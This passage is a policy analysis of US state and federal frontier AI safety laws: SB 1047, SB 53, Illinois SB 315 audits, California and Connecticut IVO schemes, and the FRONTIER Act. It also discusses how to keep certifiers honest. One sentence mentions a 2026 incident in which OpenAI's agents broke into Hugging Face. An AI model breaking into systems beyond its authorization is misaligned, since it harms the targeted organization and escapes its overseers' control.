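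Frontier AI is furthest from the older industries in its technical standards. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as nascent. The lack of mature standards is a bigger obstacle to certification than to auditing. INPO began without a finished standard and developed its inspections over its first few years by studying what needed inspecting. Because it graded plants, it could tell one that it was doing badly before anyone had defined an exact line between pass and fail. An AI inspectorate could start the same way, although AI models, unlike reactors, change too quickly for inspectors to learn from one visit to the next.

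Even with settled standards, a company could change a product after outsiders have formed their view of it, as happened with the FAA. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, that findings lapse when those conditions change, and that a major update trigger a new review. A developer that releases several versions of a model in a year would find this much more demanding than a single examination before launch.

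## State safety laws from California's SB 1047 to Illinois's mandatory audits

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, so most of the American rules that bind developers come from the states. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required an outside audit every year. In 2026, it supported Illinois's SB 315, which has the same requirement and is now law. Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, after hesitating over the California one. Both companies accepted compulsory audits, but these are less than certification and don't start until 2028.

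### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. The entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board.

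The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If it didn't and people were hurt, the state's attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. A company that took reasonable care would have met its duty, so the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) overstated the final bill when it asked the governor for a veto and complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability." But nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for such a new technology.

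Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, similarly wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent and would discourage them from releasing open models, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta had more reason to worry than most, since a company that publishes a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies. A Meta representative told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the bill would be hard to fix by amendment. ThePrint reported that Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

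OpenAI (2024) objected on different grounds in its letter of August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle biological, nuclear and similar risks because these were matters of national security. He said states that tried to build the same expertise would compete with those agencies for scarce staff, and he warned that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Wiener was nearly right, although Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. Kwon didn't call any of the developer's duties too strict, and he never mentioned the audit.

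Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day. In July it had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many but not all of its suggestions. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were.

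### SB 53, a year later

Wiener tried again with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The table compares it with SB 1047 and the law Illinois passed in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
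| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training cost, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The change in the main duty probably mattered most to developers. Under SB 1047, a company could do everything in its safety protocol and still lose in court after a disaster, if the court decided that the protocol had been inadequate. Under SB 53, a company gets into trouble mainly for breaking its own published promises, misleading people about them or failing to report an incident. It can estimate the cost of avoiding this in advance. (A victim can still sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 left alone.)

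SB 53 requires no outside evaluation, audit or certification, although a developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. As a result, California relies on what companies publish and on employees who report wrongdoing.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), instead urged Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had a federal agreement, so the proposal would have required nothing new of it. SB 53 includes a much narrower version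 of this idea, under which the state can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law once Newsom had signed it. A company risks very little by praising a law that has already passed, so Anthropic's earlier endorsement is better evidence of real support.

### New York's state office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. It imposes similar duties but has the government do more of the checking, through a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that assesses large developers and reports on them each year.

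Accounts differ on whether New York also requires an audit. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no audit requirement like Illinois's in New York or California. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) grouped New York's amended RAISE Act with laws that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The law firms are more likely to be right because they compared the texts of the laws.

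### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report on it but doesn't need an auditor.

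From 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority.

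If a company's framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and to have a named executive approve the results, the auditor would check that the tests took place, that the executive saw the results and that the executive could have withheld approval. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the tests were any good or whether the company set a sensible danger threshold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the resulting accountability real but modest, and urges other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework.

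Companies also have an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are easier to comply with than precise ones. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that expects a bad audit could promise less the following year. It would have to do so publicly, which may deter a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

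### Who performs the audit, and who sees it

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must show competence and have experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. The Act doesn't license auditors or require developers to change them periodically, so auditors still have an incentive to please the developer to win the next year's contract.

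TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which was more about standards than about finding auditors. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier developers. The NYU center suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, could issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

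Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. However, the company can require them to read the materials on its premises, forbid them to remove documents and restrict their note-taking. These restrictions help ease fears of theft, but they would make it hard for anyone to check an auditor's work later. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct access to models. An auditor who wants to repeat the company's tests, as Brundage and colleagues expect at the second of their four levels, might have to argue that a model counts as one of the necessary materials.

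Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, where it can do so safely. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company's redactions still apply. The Act doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over redactions, a job that Brundage and colleagues would give to an arbitrator.

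### What follows a bad audit

A company can keep selling its model after a terrible audit, so the audit is not certification, even though the lead auditor has to sign a statement "certifying the results". But a company violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework or to get an audit, so the attorney general could use a critical report as the starting point for a case. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Didech's colleagues added language explicitly barring private citizens from suing under it, but the Act leaves other laws in force, so an injured person could still bring a negligence claim and try to use the audit as evidence.

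These are small penalties for such companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a single violation is a little over two days' revenue, and the biggest developers earn far more. If the decision to cooperate depended only on the fine, as in the two-developer game, a company might reasonably prefer to pay it. The Act probably relies more on embarrassment and on large companies' reluctance to break the law openly.

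From January 1, 2027, to operate a frontier model in Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying the company and its main owners, and pay its share of the cost of administering the Act. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Legislators moved the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit, so the public might not see a report until well after that date.

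### Who supported the Illinois law

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had testified in favor. Anthropic claims it was the first AI lab to support the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. CBS News lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments clarifying auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

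OpenAI took a less direct route, backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, earlier in 2026. That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency, much as Lehane had proposed to California. Anthropic opposed the bill, and experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. WIRED reported that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. That is hard to believe, since the shield was the main point of the bill.

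Startups with revenue below $500 million don't need an audit, but Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of startups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Brundage and colleagues guessed that an audit at their lowest level would cost up to $600,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Kudon made a stronger argument when he said that Illinois, by adding audits, was departing from the common standard that companies had asked states to adopt.

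Neither CBS News nor Shaw Local named Google, Meta or xAI among the bill's supporters. According to the law firm Akerman, xAI sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, the federal government joined the suit on xAI's side, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Talk of a shift from opposition to acceptance therefore applies mostly to OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic.

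### Election spending

Public statements are easy to make, so AI companies' spending is also useful evidence of their positions. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that these companies have put significant resources into shaping state and federal policy. Much of this goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

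The largest of these political groups, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It favors a single national framework over differing state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. According to press reports in February 2026, Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections that year, beginning in Texas and Illinois. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

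These sums include both promises and donations, and nobody can say how much of the money concerned any particular law. They are still a reason for some caution about OpenAI's change of position, because while the company was endorsing one state law, its president was funding a campaign against the sponsor of another. Brockman isn't OpenAI, and a person could consistently want one national rule and accept similar state laws in the meantime. But his spending would be odd if the company wanted state safety laws to spread.

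### Why OpenAI came to accept an audit

Perhaps the laws simply became weaker. SB 53 removed the duties that Meta and the Chamber of Commerce had complained about most, and Illinois also left them out. But Illinois restored the audit and the 72-hour deadline and set a higher maximum penalty than SB 53, and OpenAI still supported its law. So this explanation works only if liability and shutdown duties bothered developers much more than audits did. That seems plausible. OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 did not mention the audit, and the company's support for SB 3444 suggests that it cared about liability, despite what Lehane said afterwards. But the letter contained no objection to liability either.

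The incidents of 2026 don't explain this law well. Both chambers passed SB 315 in May, and Pritzker signed it several days before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year. Didech had already included outside audits in an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Earlier events may have helped persuade legislators. At the signing, Didech mentioned a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous to release to the public. It's less clear that these events changed any developer's mind.

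OpenAI's own explanation is that it wants predictable rules. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls the strategy "reverse federalism," in which enough states pass matching laws to create a national standard without Congress. NPR Illinois reported that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a developer can't easily avoid them. A developer that already has to comply with two such laws needs to do little more to comply with a third that closely resembles them. Law firms disagree about whether the three laws match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized, while another firm's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork.

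A company that mainly wanted to prevent stricter laws would also praise uniformity. Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. This is close to what Kwon told California in 2024. OpenAI has changed its mind about whether states should regulate frontier safety at all, but it still doesn't want state officials examining its models. The Illinois law doesn't require them to. A private firm that OpenAI chooses and pays will audit the company's compliance with the Act.

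The most likely explanation is a combination of lighter liability and predictable duties. The two are hard to separate, because a law that holds a company to its own promises is both weaker and more predictable than one that lets a court decide what was reasonable. OpenAI supported the Illinois law even though its mandatory audit departed from the template, which is slight evidence that predictability isn't the whole explanation.

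Developers' responses would be more informative if Congress proposed a single national law with SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. A developer that mostly wanted uniform rules should be willing to accept it, while one that mostly wanted weak rules should fight it. It would also help to know which amendments each company requested in private. If OpenAI endorsed SB 315 only after trying and failing to remove the audit, it was probably making the best of a law it expected to pass. Google and Meta provide a better test of the incidents' effect than OpenAI does. If either endorses a close copy of SB 315 in another state, after not endorsing the original, something other than the text must have changed its position.

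## Licensed private certifiers in California, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois lets a developer hire any auditor with suitable experience. Other legislators want the government to approve the auditors first, and some would give legal protection to companies that pass an audit. They call an approved auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). Connecticut has created a pilot, and California passed a voluntary scheme in September 2026 after removing most of the legal protection. A bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire an IVO but give them no protection from lawsuits.

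### How licensing is meant to work

The idea of licensing private certifiers comes from Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. Its main promoter is Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no money from corporations. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* keeps the first steps of their scheme, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, here called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each IVO then writes technical criteria for judging whether a company has done enough to meet those outcomes, and companies that want a certificate submit their models for checking.

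If a model passes, the company can advertise a seal of approval, and the state may also give the company some protection in court. The model loses its certificate if it later stops meeting the standard, and an IVO loses its license if it is no longer independent.

This certification is voluntary, so a developer that refuses it loses only the seal and the legal protection. Fathom expects the seal to give safer companies an advantage over their competitors, but in the two-developer game, this kind of advantage shrank as more companies earned it. Legal protection, however, is worth just as much to a company when its rivals have it too, so what happened to that protection is the most important part of SB 813's history.

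### How SB 813 lost its certificates

An early version of SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each applicant would have needed a plan for dealing with high-impact risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion and autonomous models. The certifiers would have certified models and applications and withdrawn certificates from any that stopped meeting their requirements.

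In return, a certified developer would have received a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume it took due care unless the other side proved otherwise. This would have applied in lawsuits over injury or property damage, as long as the model was certified when the harm occurred.

McNerney removed the presumption when he rewrote the bill around a new state commission. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes this version, dated January 2026, and names Fathom as the bill's source. By June the bill also had the commission writing two sets of standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Ordinary auditors would have checked whether an AI system met state law, and IVOs whether it went well beyond the law.

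The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about industries as different as healthcare, finance and transport. TechNet, the technology trade group that also criticized the Illinois audits, said that California's idea of what exceeds the law might conflict with Ohio's and Connecticut's. The committee listed no frontier developer by name among the bill's supporters and opponents. In July McNerney agreed to several amendments, including a new clause on how courts should treat audits. Before the final vote, legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards. The state senate approved the amended bill 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 9.

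### What survived in the California law

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide what an auditor must show to become an IVO and when to suspend one. The grounds for suspension must include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The text doesn't require anyone to publish the findings about a particular developer.

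The law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and a company isn't liable merely for failing to follow a standard. The text doesn't mention a certificate for a model, and it says the state isn't endorsing any AI system. California will therefore approve auditors for voluntary audits, which is much less than the certification proposed in the early bill.

One legal benefit survived. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the court doesn't have to presume anything from it, and the burden of proof doesn't shift. American courts already tend to treat compliance with industry standards in roughly this way, so the clause probably adds little. It also doesn't require that an IVO performed the audit.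 The clause could hurt a developer, since it applies to both sides and a plaintiff may want to tell the jury about any weaknesses the auditor found.

Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) as "auditors: registration." Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the Assembly committee that analyzed SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version, under which auditors would enroll with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when performing audits under state law. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the public could also report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency expected the program to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

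A register may matter more for future laws than for current ones. California legislators had put audit requirements into several AI bills, including SB 53, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee attributed the failures more to this gap than to a lack of interest in audits. If it was right, a register would remove one of the better arguments against the next bill.

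### What protection in court is worth

An invented example shows how much the form of legal protection matters. Suppose certifying a model costs a developer $45 million, including the cost of delay. The developer has a 5 percent chance of being sued for $2 billion over a serious accident, and a 60 percent chance of losing if sued. Its expected liability is therefore $60 million (0.05 × 0.60 × $2 billion).

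| | Chance of losing if sued | Expected liability | Saving from the certificate | Saving minus $45 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 60 percent | $60 million | None | Not applicable |
| Certificate with a rebuttable presumption | 40 percent | $40 million | $20 million | −$25 million |
| Certificate with a full safe harbor | 0 percent | $0 | $60 million | +$15 million |

A developer that cares only about money would turn down the presumption and accept the safe harbor. But the safe harbor works by taking away accident victims' claims, which were worth $60 million on average. Even victims with a good case get nothing if the developer held a certificate.

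The presumption would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of losing to less than 15 percent or if certification cost less than $20 million. Reducing the cost looks more promising. If delay accounted for $40 million of the $45 million, an IVO could bring the total down to about $18 million by doing most of its work during the developer's own testing, and so shortening the delay by two thirds. The presumption would then be worth the cost, and victims could still sue.

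Legal protection also attracts the wrong companies. The presumption alone would save $60 million for a developer with a 15 percent chance of being sued, three times what it would save the developer in the table. Companies that are confident in their safeguards have more reason to volunteer for an ordinary audit, but a company that expects to be sued gains more from legal protection, provided it can find an IVO that will pass it.

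A certificate can also make a company less careful afterwards. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a lawsuit from 5 percent to 4 percent. An uncertified developer would buy it, because it saves $12 million in expected liability. A developer with the presumption would save only $8 million, and one with a safe harbor would save nothing, so neither would buy it. Protection in court therefore makes models safer only if the IVO requires at least as much care as developers would have taken to avoid lawsuits.

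### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has gone further than California in attaching a legal benefit to certification. Under a broad AI law enacted in spring 2026, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but not fully shield it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Connecticut's law came months before California's SB 813, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the first AI safety law of its kind in the country.

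Five IVOs are few enough for a state department to watch closely, and might be enough for some competition. It's less clear why a frontier developer would take part. Connecticut has about 1 percent of the American population. If the same share of the lawsuits in the example fell under its law, a presumption as strong as the one in the table would save the developer $200,000, far too little to cover $45 million. A smaller company that sells hiring or banking software in the state might find the certificate more worthwhile, since its product would be cheaper to certify and more of its legal risk would be local.

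Fathom proposes that states recognize each other's standards, as they do with driver's licenses. A certificate could then affect lawsuits across much of the country. This would require many states to set up similar schemes, and interest so far is uneven. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs, and Ohio legislators have a bill. Mutual recognition would also encourage IVOs to get licensed in the state with the least demanding requirements.

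### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Congress could create a national system in one step. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced its frontier safety provisions as H.R. 9925, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The House sent the bill to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

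The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by size. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or began to | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government, report regularly on risks from models used internally |
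| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. The sponsors have narrowed the IVO requirement since the June draft, which would have covered any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Because a company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and avoid even the annual audit as long as its revenue stayed low.

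The annual audit for large developers closely follows Illinois's, with some improvements. The auditor has access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the government can set minimum requirements for the framework.

### What a federal IVO would do

The IVO has a harder job than the auditor. It assesses whether a developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. The bill defines "adequate" as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

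This standard leaves the IVO with much to decide. Suppose a model might save thousands of lives by speeding up drug research but also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic. An IVO would have to estimate both the benefit and the risk and decide how to compare them. A developer could argue that a more useful model justifies more risk, even though part of the benefit would go to its shareholders while the risk would fall on everyone. Regulations could settle some of this, but the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or how certain they must be.

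To get a license, an applicant must show that it's independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Once hired, the IVO reports at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a bad finding before officials hear of it. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then gives its opinion on whether that's enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report again within a week.

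The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of each report. Officials can demand the full version, and the Under Secretary can review a redaction that looks excessive. Illinois has neither of these protections.

### What happens after a bad report

The bill doesn't require a certificate before a developer releases a model, so the IVO performs an unusually demanding audit. A developer that refuses access or doesn't respond to a report can be fined up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. For a company at the top tier's revenue threshold, a year of refusal could cost $365 million, or about 22 percent of its average annual revenue. Illinois's largest fine for a single violation is $3 million.

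But a developer can respond to a report by disagreeing with it. The bill requires the company to describe how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations but sets no penalty for an inadequate plan. It leaves the Under Secretary to define, by regulation, when a correction is mandatory. If the Under Secretary never does so, a developer could receive a series of bad reports and keep selling its model, with some damage to its reputation.

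The exception is an emergency, when an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO then has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years.

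In Braithwaite's account, a regulator needs a range of sanctions between advice and a ban. The FRONTIER Act has strong measures for emergencies and for companies that hide information, but little for ordinary cases of poor safeguards.

The new office is another weak point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the Under Secretary would have to do, from licensing IVOs to redefining which companies the law covers. The bill creates the position in a definition and has no section on staff or budget. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs, and developers would have a year to hire one after the first was ready for work. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, and the office met every deadline and licensed an IVO immediately, the first developers wouldn't have to hire one until about mid-2028.

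### Choosing a lenient certifier

The main objection to IVOs is that the developer hires them. AI Frontiers argues that this gives an IVO a financial reason to relax its standards. Even if no developer asks for a favorable result, IVOs will notice if the ones that are easiest to work with get hired.

Suppose an IVO expects to earn $50 million from each client over several years, and reporting a serious weakness brings a 50 percent chance of losing that client. Reporting then costs the IVO $25 million on average, while staying quiet puts its license at risk. If the IVO has one client, it would lose $50 million along with its license, so staying quiet is more profitable unless the chance of losing the license is above 50 percent. With five clients it would lose $250 million, so a chance above 10 percent is enough to make reporting more profitable.

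Licensing therefore works best when each IVO has many clients. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has only about five companies. If one IVO served them all, the government could hardly revoke its license, because nobody else would be ready to do the assessments. If several IVOs shared the market, each would depend heavily on one or two developers.

The bill addresses part of this problem. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO with doubts therefore has a good reason to put them in writing. The regulations must also cover conflicts of interest, and the GAO would report every year on whether the market is competitive and independent. But the bill doesn't limit how often a developer can change IVOs or require it to explain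 why.

It also protects IVOs from lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless a victim proves willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A careless IVO would therefore lose at most its license and its reputation. The protection has a practical purpose, since few organizations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it resembles the protection that credit rating agencies had before 2008, which Hadfield and Clark cite as a warning.

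### Insurers and the history of Underwriters Laboratories

AI Frontiers proposes replacing IVOs with mandatory liability insurance. (The essay treats SB 813 as a failed bill. Its liability protection did fail, but the bill did not.) An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the accidents, so it has a reason to examine the company properly. In the earlier example, the insurer would need to charge an uncertified developer at least $60 million to cover a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit. If better safeguards cut that chance to 3 percent, the expected payout would fall to $36 million, and the insurer could offer a large discount to a developer that adopted them.

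Underwriters Laboratories began in a similar way. In the 1890s, fire insurers were worried about electric wiring, which was new and whose risks they didn't know how to price. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 with their backing and tested products for them. The insurers wanted accurate results because they paid for fire damage.

Underwriters Laboratories kept its reputation after manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' money, so being paid by the company under inspection evidently doesn't always ruin a certifier's credibility. But the laboratory has so many clients that it can risk offending any one of them, and shops, building inspectors and insurers have their own reasons to care whether its mark is reliable. A certifier of frontier models would have neither advantage at first.

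Insurance is also a poor fit for the largest risks. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, so it has no greater financial reason to prevent the worse one. Insurers learned from frequent fire losses, but they can't wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out whether their prices were right. Some insurers already want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and a requirement to buy insurance achieves little if nobody will sell it. A government also can't combine insurance with a full safe harbor, because a company that nobody can sue has no liability to insure.

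Insurers could still handle mid-sized accidents well, such as a cyberattack that costs a few hundred million dollars. For anything larger, a government would need another way to check that the developer's safeguards are adequate.

### Other ways to keep certifiers honest

The most direct remedy is for the government to assign an IVO to each developer. The IVO then wouldn't lose clients by being strict. But officials might choose badly, or choose a hostile IVO for a company they disliked. A random draw would prevent favoritism but might send biosecurity specialists to a company whose main danger is hacking. Assignment would also weaken the competition that led people to propose private certifiers, since a better IVO wouldn't attract more work.

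Pooled funding, in which every developer pays into a common fund, would stop a company from withholding a fee. It would help less if developers still chose their own IVO, because an IVO paid per client by the fund would still want to be chosen. It would work better if developers were also assigned their reviewers, as at INPO.

Government could also let developers keep choosing their IVO but make that choice harder to abuse. A five-year contract that neither side could end early without the Under Secretary's consent would let an IVO report problems in the first year without losing the next four years of work. The IVO would probably become more lenient as renewal approached, and a developer stuck with an incompetent one would have a legitimate complaint. Still, this would cost little and fit easily into the FRONTIER Act.

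### What the developers have proposed

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification. Fathom has promoted the idea for two years and has an interest in finding agreement. Companies can also agree on the phrase "independent verification" while disagreeing about who pays the verifier and what happens if a model fails.

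Anthropic's proposals are the most specific. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it too early to say what the standards should be. In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly committee quotes at length, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules like those for aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would be certification with a deployment standard, which goes further than the FRONTIER Act.

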